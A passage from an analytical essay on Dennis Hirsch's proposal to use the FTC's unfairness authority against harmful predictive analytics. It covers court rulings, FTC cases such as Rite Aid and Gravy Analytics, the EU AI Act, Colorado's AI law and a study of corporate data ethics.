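The third condition leaves the answer open. Hirsch counts both the lost credit and the damage to society's commitments to fairness and free will as harms, and the FTC would have to weigh them against cheaper loans for other borrowers. Better data would settle part of the dispute. If the people the lender refuses default hardly more often than anyone else, the lender can claim little benefit from refusing them. If they default much more often, the FTC has to decide how large a saving for other borrowers would justify denying them credit, and the statute doesn't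 specify how to weigh the two.

Existing law does not decide the matter either, because two commissioners who agreed on every fact could cite sound law for opposite conclusions. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act stops employers and health insurers from penalising people for a genetic risk, which suggests that Americans dislike this kind of treatment. But Congress did not extend the act to lenders, and life insurers may lawfully charge more to people in poor health.

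### Injury to dignity and conflicts of value

The test handles financial harm, such as a lost loan, better than it handles loss of privacy. According to the 1980 statement, emotional and other subjective harms "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". A footnote allows exceptions in extreme cases and cites the law against harassing late-night calls by debt collectors. MacCarthy would go further and count harm to feelings or dignity whenever a reasonable person would consider it genuine.

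Hirsch records this disagreement in a footnote, but his main text moves too quickly from arguing that lost jobs and loans are substantial injuries to concluding that the privacy effects of big data are too. Target's pregnancy score shows why this doesn't follow, because a woman who receives a disguised coupon has lost no money. The FTC could reply that the 1980 statement covers a significant risk of concrete harm, and that a list of pregnant women might reach their employers, but it would need evidence that this was likely. Otherwise, Hirsch's proposed test may not cover the secret inference, which was the starting point of his case against individual control.

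A more general doubt is whether weighing costs and benefits can settle conflicts between values. In *Privacy Law's Precautionary Principle Problem*, Thierer argues that privacy is subjective and that consumer protection has traditionally required a clear showing of actual harm. Still, he wants more benefit-cost analysis and complains that advocates of regulation ignore the cost of restricting new services in advance.

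Hirsch argues that the FTC need not settle the philosophical questions, because legislatures and courts have already said which privacy injuries and which kinds of discrimination matter. That argument works for an algorithm that disadvantages women, but much less well for the heart-attack loans, where existing law supports either conclusion. A better defence is that the lender already makes these judgements, in private and with an interest in the result. A commission would have to publish its reasons, and a court could review them.

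### Consent as a regulatory tool

MacCarthy accepts that people cannot foresee what companies will infer. He compares relying on informed consent to letting people choose their own exposure to toxic substances at work, but he still gives consent a large role. He would forbid the most harmful uses even with consent and allow uses of great public benefit, such as medical research, without it. He places the remaining uses in a "realm of consent", with opt-in rules for the more worrying ones and opt-out rules for the more valuable ones. According to Hirsch, MacCarthy would put most harms from data mining in this middle group and require notice and affirmative consent. Hirsch would instead weigh the harms and benefits of every use that injures privacy or equality.

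MacCarthy's position is more consistent than it looks, because he treats consent mainly as a way of setting the default. Few people change a default, so an opt-in rule discourages a practice and an opt-out rule encourages it. The national Do Not Call list worked on this principle. It left telemarketing legal but gave people an easy way to stop the calls.

This is a sensible way to deal with nuisances, which people recognise and can refuse without losing much. It does not work for a loan, because the lender can make consent a condition of applying. MacCarthy himself suggests that policymakers might ban the use of online behavioural profiles in decisions about jobs, insurance and credit, or apply the protections of the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That act restricts how companies use credit data and does not let people opt out. For decisions of this kind, his view is close to Hirsch's.

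### The backlash of the 1970s

The FTC has tried a bold reading of unfairness before. In 1978 it proposed to ban all television advertising aimed at children under eight, along with ads to older children for sugary foods linked to tooth decay. It had seventeen rulemakings under way at the time. Mnookin and Foote (1980) criticised the advertising proposal for relying on unfairness, which had few legal precedents, instead of the well-established ground of deception. Congress withheld the agency's funding, and the FTC shut down for several days. The FTC issued its 1980 policy statement as part of its retreat.

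In *The Folklore of Unfairness* (2021), Luke Herrine, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues that the initiatives were popular and that the businesses whose profits they threatened led the backlash. He disputes the usual view that self-righteous officials overreached. Congress had encouraged the rule on children's advertising. LPE Project's *Historicizing Consumer Protection* adds that for most of the decade Congress had complained that the FTC was too timid.

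Herrine also denies that the 1980 test made unfairness a narrow doctrine. His later *Unfairness, Reconstructed* attributes the narrowing to the officials who ran the FTC under President Reagan and afterwards. They assumed that markets correct themselves once consumers have good information, and mostly kept to deception cases. He reads the test's wording as allowing the FTC to act against imbalances of power between sellers and consumers.

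If Herrine is right, Hirsch's proposal needs new commissioners more than a new statute. But the history is not very reassuring politically, because an organised industry defeated a popular agency that had congressional support. The companies that profit from predictive analytics are no weaker than the breakfast cereal makers were.

### Congress or the commission

The abstract of *From Individual Control to Social Protection* calls the FTC's unfairness authority a comprehensive and politically legitimate way to set limits that needs no new legislation. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission to the FTC, Berin Szóka (2022), the president of a technology policy think tank, agrees that notice and choice has failed but says that Congress must choose what replaces it. He relies on two constitutional doctrines. The major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress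 to decide matters of vast economic and political significance, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing over its legislative power at all.

Szóka argues that general rules about data would plainly raise a major question. One estimate he cites puts the lost innovation from an American copy of Europe's data protection law at $71 billion. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, replied that defining unfair practices has been the agency's central job for almost a century. Szóka answers that the EPA has always protected the environment, yet it still lost a major questions case in the Supreme Court in 2022.

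The FTC has a better reply, which is that Congress deliberately defined its authority in general words. When Congress created the agency in 1914, it considered listing unfair practices and decided that this would be "an endless task". Szóka also accepts that the FTC may pursue more subjective harms case by case, which is how Hirsch expected it to proceed. Individual rulings give companies less certainty than a rule, but they let the commission learn about a new field before it commits to a rule. Szóka's objection is therefore strongest against a general code for predictive analytics and much weaker against an order to one lender.

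Selbst and Barocas (2023), in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, develop the case-by-case approach for discriminatory AI. Civil rights statutes mostly cover particular decisions, such as hiring, lending and renting. The FTC could act against other kinds of business, and against companies that sell discriminatory tools without making the decisions themselves. Selbst and Barocas would have the FTC build up standards through guidance and published settlements, as it did for data security. Koepke, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Comments on the FTC's proposed rulemaking on commercial surveillance and data security*, wanted a rule instead, and argued that discriminatory practices often easily meet the three conditions. Szóka objected that no court had ever considered discrimination as a form of unfairness. Settlements cannot substitute for a court decision, since they show only what a company agreed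 to.

### What the courts have decided

When Hirsch wrote in 2015, his legal argument depended on an unfinished case. Hackers had broken into the Wyndham hotel chain's computers three times, and the FTC alleged that the chain's poor security was unfair to customers. Wyndham replied that the agency had no authority over data security and had never published rules on it. A district court rejected both arguments in 2014. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the FTC's authority in August 2015 and found that the statute itself had given Wyndham fair notice. The company settled that December.

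The ruling supports Hirsch on jurisdiction but gives little guidance on how to weigh a prediction's benefits against its harms. A hotel's weak security benefits only the hotel, which saves money, whereas a lender's model may make credit cheaper for many customers.

LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, had more success against the FTC than Wyndham did. After a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients became available on a file-sharing network, the FTC ordered the company to adopt a reasonable security programme. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Atlanta threw the order out because it was too vague to enforce. By the same logic, the FTC could not order a lender just to use analytics fairly, but it could order the lender to stop counting marriage counselling against customers. The court also said the FTC must find its standards of unfairness in the Constitution, statutes or common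 law. That makes Hirsch's list of public policies more important than the wording of the 1994 amendment suggests.

*AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) weakened the FTC's remedies. A payday lender had challenged an order to pay $1.27 billion, and the Supreme Court held unanimously that the provision the FTC had long used to seek such payments directly in court allowed only injunctions. The FTC can still recover money for consumers in other ways, but if no existing rule forbids a practice, it must first win an administrative order and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That will seldom be true of a new kind of prediction, so a company may have to stop using it but can probably keep what it earned. A rule would let the FTC seek penalties and refunds from companies that break it, but a broader rule would be more vulnerable to the challenge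 Szóka describes.

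## The argument in practice and in AI regulation

### A bill for the FTC

Hirsch's profile at Ohio State University describes his 2020 article as one of the inspirations for the Algorithmic Fairness Act, a bill that Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced in the US Senate on 17 December 2020. Hirsch's employer is the only source for this connection, and Coons's announcement does not mention him. However, the bill and the article both rely on the FTC's power under Section 5. The announcement describes a bill directing the FTC to use Section 5 against algorithmic eligibility determinations that are unfair under the agency's existing standard (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Sen. Coons introduces legislation to ensure consumers are treated fairly by algorithms*, 2020). These are decisions about a person's access to education, employment, housing, health insurance or other services (summary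 in LegiList, *Algorithmic Fairness Act of 2020*, 2020).

The announcement gives bias and incorrect data as the two reasons the FTC might find a determination unfair. Companies would have had to keep a record of how they built each algorithm, what data it used and what determinations it produced. They would also have had to tell consumers about a determination, show them the information behind it and let them correct mistakes.

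These provisions would have helped a job applicant whom an algorithm had confused with someone else. They would have done less for Hirsch's borrower with a higher risk of a heart attack, because the lender's data may be accurate and the borrower belongs to no protected group. The bill probably would not have covered Target's pregnancy score, because sending a coupon is not a decision about eligibility.

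Hirsch thinks the FTC already has the power the bill refers to, so the bill's main effect would have been to instruct the agency to use it. That instruction would also have weakened the objection that the agency lacks clear authority over algorithms. But the bill had no cosponsors, according to the congressional listing *Senator Christopher A. Coons*, and went to the Commerce Committee on the day Coons introduced it. That Congress ended 17 days later, and the bill lapsed.

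In an earlier opinion piece, Hirsch complained that nobody at a House hearing on the FTC's unfairness authority had mentioned its use against harms from big data. Ohio State University reports that he has since testified on AI law and governance before the FTC and the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law.

### The FTC's unfairness cases under Lina Khan

The FTC came much closer to Hirsch's approach while Lina Khan chaired it, from June 2021 to January 2025. Khan and two of her senior officials, Samuel Levine and Stephanie Nguyen, defended the agency's record in *After Notice and Choice*, a 2025 article in the *Stanford Law Review*. They wanted to replace reliance on disclosure and consent with substantive limits based on unfairness. They did not necessarily get this idea from Hirsch. He and his colleagues list Danielle Citron, Frank Pasquale, Woodrow Hartzog and Mark MacCarthy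 among the scholars who had looked to unfairness law for limits on predictive analytics.

Khan's FTC first considered a general rule. In August 2022 it published 95 questions about "commercial surveillance", including whether consent still worked and what to do about algorithmic discrimination. It had not proposed a rule by the time Khan left, so its policy consisted of individual cases.

The best known of them concerned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that the company had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. When a camera matched a customer to a picture in its database, staff received an alert and might follow or search her, order her to leave, or call the police. The matches were often wrong. Over five days, a single picture produced more than 900 alerts in over 130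 stores. False matches were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. One false match led staff to search an 11-year-old girl.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement that banned it for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had built from them. The ban is a substantive limit in Hirsch's sense, since Rite Aid could not avoid it by posting a sign or asking customers to consent.

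The case fits the unfairness test easily, though, because the system worked so badly. A false accusation injures the customer, who could not avoid it because Rite Aid did not tell shoppers about the cameras, and a faulty match does little to prevent theft. The FTC did not have to decide whether a shop may use an accurate system. Hirsch's harder examples concern predictions accurate enough to be profitable.

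The FTC's cases against data brokers were closer to those examples. It sued Kochava in 2022 for selling location data that could reveal visits to abortion clinics, places of worship and shelters. A federal judge in Idaho dismissed the first complaint in 2023 because the FTC had not alleged enough facts to show a likely injury. In February 2024 he allowed an amended complaint to proceed and accepted that an invasion of privacy could itself be a substantial injury. The ruling was preliminary and came from one trial judge, but if other courts agree, the FTC could challenge a secret inference without showing that anyone had lost money.

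In December 2024 the agency went further in a case against Gravy Analytics. It alleged that the company had used people's movements to infer their health decisions, political activities and religious views, and it treated selling those inferences as a separate unfair practice. In Hirsch's terms, the movements are surface data and the religious views are latent data. The case matches his argument more closely than any other from this period. It ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on whether selling an inference is unfair.

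### Changes since January 2025

Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's two Republican commissioners, dissented from that part of the Gravy Analytics case. He agreed that a broker acts unfairly if it sells precise location data without making sure people consented to its collection. But he thought the FTC Act placed no limit on what a company could infer from data it had acquired lawfully. President Trump made him chairman the following month.

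Ferguson holds a strict form of the control paradigm, in which consent to the collection of data also determines what a company may later infer from it. The statute doesn't settle whether he or Hirsch is right, but its three conditions do not distinguish collecting data from analysing it, which favours Hirsch's reading. However, an agency whose chairman rejects that reading is unlikely to bring cases based on it.

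It may also undo earlier ones. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of unfairly providing a tool that produced false customer reviews. Its order banned the company from offering a review-writing service. In December 2025 the commission set the order aside, citing the AI Action Plan, in which the Trump administration had told the agency to reconsider past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. Rytr's tool wrote text and did not predict anything about people, so the reversal has little bearing on the merits of Hirsch's test. But it shows how easily a new majority can withdraw a limit that exists only in an order against one company.

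The president's influence over the commission has also grown. By law, no more than three of the five commissioners may belong to one party, and since 1935 the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to protect them from dismissal over policy. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The Court let Slaughter's removal stand while it considered her challenge, *Trump v. Slaughter*, and heard the case that December. While the ruling was pending, senators questioned the commission's remaining leaders at a Senate committee's oversight hearing. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the administration of "neutering the FTC", according to Tech Policy Press' *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*. Ted Cruz, its Republican chairman, thought Trump had the authority to fire the commissioners and expected the Court to agree.

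Cantwell also raised *AMG Capital Management*, the decision that took away the FTC's usual way of getting refunds. According to *FTC Oversight Hearing*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, she said the money recovered for consumers had dropped significantly since then. After the hearing, she reintroduced a bill to restore the FTC's power to get refunds.

These events weaken Hirsch's case for relying on the FTC more than his case for social protection. A policy that an agency makes one case at a time lasts only as long as the agency's leaders support it. The FTC can stop bringing a type of case without giving reasons, but it would have to follow a public procedure to repeal a rule, and only Congress could repeal a statute.

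Someone could reply that this is how a democracy should handle contested judgements. If weighing cheaper loans against fairness is a choice between values, voters should be able to change who makes it, and closer presidential control arguably makes the choice more accountable. The reply has some force for borderline cases such as the heart-attack loans, but it is less convincing as a reason to protect borrowers under some presidents and not others, especially when a lender's model may affect them for years.

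Many states have consumer laws that also prohibit unfair practices, and their attorneys general can enforce them whatever the FTC does. Hirsch's general argument depends on a public authority that can set limits, and a state could be that authority, although companies would then face different limits in different states.

### Consent, procedure and limits in AI laws

Legislatures have begun to write laws for AI, and these laws rely much less on consent than privacy law does. Most rely on procedure instead. A company must test its system, keep records, explain its decisions or let people appeal, but it may generally still use the system's predictions.

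| Law | Role of consent | Procedures | Substantive limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Fairness Act (proposed 2020) | None in the announced provisions | Records, notice and correction of data | The FTC's unfairness standard |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Consent does not make them lawful | Few, mainly for police use of facial recognition | Bans on named uses |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None in the act, though EU privacy law also applies | Risk management, data quality checks, documentation and human oversight | Few limits on the decision itself |
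| Colorado's AI law as passed in 2024 | Companies must mention any existing right to opt out of profiling | Impact assessments, reasons, correction and appeal | A duty of reasonable care against discrimination |

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's bans, which took effect in February 2025, are the clearest example of social protection in any of these laws. One forbids systems that infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, such as a picture of her face. It bans inferring latent data from surface data, but only when the surface data is biometric, so it would not stop a company from predicting the same traits from Facebook likes, as Kosinski and his co-authors did in 2013.

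Another ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. A business that detected early dementia in customers and offered them predatory loans could well break it. The act also forbids some kinds of social scoring, in which people are rated over time by their behaviour or characteristics and the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. CompuCredit's practice of cutting the credit of people who paid for marriage counselling might qualify. The list of prohibited practices reduces the regulator's discretion but doesn't remove it, because a regulator would still have to decide whether a halved credit limit is disproportionate, which is much the same judgement that Hirsch would have the FTC make.

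The act permits most systems that assess people's creditworthiness but treats them as high-risk. The supplier of a lender's system must manage risks, use suitable data and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The lender could use a system that meets all these duties and still refuse borrowers with a raised risk of a heart attack, unless another law prohibited it. The duties would mainly expose errors and hidden bias. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for lending and hiring.

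Colorado's law, passed in May 2024, covered decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar opportunities. It required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A rejected applicant would receive the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where feasible. These rights address procedural unfairness, and the duty of care addresses bias. But the duty applied only to legally protected groups, so it would have covered people at risk of a heart attack only if their condition counted as a disability.

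The Colorado legislature postponed the law's effective date from February to June 2026. In December 2025, President Trump criticised the law by name in an executive order and told the FTC to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. Hirsch had hoped that the FTC would restrict unfair predictions, but Trump asked it to help remove a state's restrictions on them, using the deception authority it had once used to enforce privacy promises.

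Narrower laws use a similar mix of methods. Hirsch and colleagues point to another Colorado statute that prohibits unfair algorithmic discrimination by insurers, and to a New York City law that requires an independent audit for bias before employers use algorithms in hiring. The insurance statute limits what insurers may do, whereas the New York law requires employers to gather information and leaves the consequences to discrimination law.

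On the whole, legislators have accepted Hirsch's view that consent is not enough, but few have adopted a general test of fairness. Procedures are easier to agree on because nobody has to decide which predictions are unfair. They help to correct mistakes, which companies often have their own reasons to fix, but do much less about predictions that are accurate, profitable and unfair.

### How companies draw the line themselves

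Where the law sets no limit, the company makes the decision. In *Business Data Ethics*, Hirsch and five co-authors studied how companies do this. Between September 2017 and March 2019 they interviewed 23 people, 14 from companies and the rest from law firms, think tanks or consultancies. They then sent a survey to 246 companies through five industry-oriented organisations. They received 51 responses, 24 of them complete, and based most of their results on 31.

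The study received funding from two Ohio State programmes and a gift from Facebook, whose data had been at the centre of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The funding is a reason for caution, and so is the sample, because companies that join privacy organisations and answer surveys about ethics are likely to be among the more careful ones. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that their results are probably more optimistic than a larger or more random sample would have given, which makes the study's unfavourable findings more persuasive than its favourable ones.

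Companies had plenty of ethical principles but little that told an employee what to do. Only three of the 14 company interviewees mentioned formal principles when they explained how their firms reached decisions. The other 11 described informal tests. One firm's lawyers used an "ear test", asking whether a proposal sounded right. Others asked whether a project was creepy, or whether somebody's grandmother would have expected her data to end up there. One technology company tried to turn its principles into a reusable set of questions and gave up after 34 pages.

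In the CompuCredit case, for example, a principle of doing good supports both sides, since lower credit limits may prevent debt but also discourage people from seeking counselling. Hirsch and colleagues conclude that companies lack a "middle layer" of policy, more specific than principles and more consistent than instinct. A few had begun to build one. Some had fixed rules, such as a retailer's refusal to accept data about customers' ethnicity from outside suppliers. A pharmaceutical company and a health care company recorded their decisions and used them as precedents. Many firms in the survey had some written policy on the risks of big data, so the gap was in guidance specific enough to settle a case.

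This supports Hirsch's thesis. These managers had largely given up on consent as a justification for advanced analytics, although it would have been convenient for their employers. They also had no settled standard to replace it, so a customer's treatment could depend on which manager heard about a project. A public standard would make treatment more consistent, and some companies might welcome one. A consultant told the researchers that firms unable to decide what is acceptable may use only 30% or 40% of their data.

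But the same evidence shows how hard the FTC's task would be. People who knew their own products and had strong incentives to avoid a scandal could not write rules in advance that settled the difficult cases, and an outside agency would know less. The firms that made progress did so by deciding cases and keeping a record, which somewhat supports Hirsch's preference for building standards case by case.

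About 80% of survey respondents said that companies gave a great deal of attention to privacy, and nearly half said the same about discrimination. Manipulation received much less attention, even though the Cambridge Analytica scandal was recent. The survey does not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that marketing departments exist to persuade customers. One retail manager judged whether something was manipulative simply by whether his colleagues felt they had gone too far. If companies overlook the harms closest to their own business, self-regulation will be weakest where Hirsch thinks people most need protection.

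In their preface, Hirsch and colleagues describe law as critical but "rarely sufficient", because technology changes quickly and regulators depend on companies to govern themselves responsibly. This view is compatible with the 2020 article and recalls Hirsch's earlier interest in environmental management systems. Company self-governance has also become a larger part of his work. The Translational Data Analytics Institute's *New Book on Business Data Ethics* (2023) presents data ethics management as the link between high-level principles and product design. Hirsch now directs the Center on Responsible AI and Governance at Ohio State, which brings together companies, academics and government under National Science Foundation sponsorship.

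Corporate data ethics also depends on the prospect of regulation, which interviewees gave as one of the main reasons their companies pursued it. Some hoped to prevent new laws, some to influence them and some to be ready before their competitors. Almost 70% of survey respondents expected new state regulation of big data within five years, and almost half expected federal regulation. More than 75% of companies in industries that had faced critical media coverage had a policy, compared with 40% of other companies, although the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. If fear of regulation was a motive, a company that sees the FTC withdrawing orders has less reason to pay for an ethics programme.
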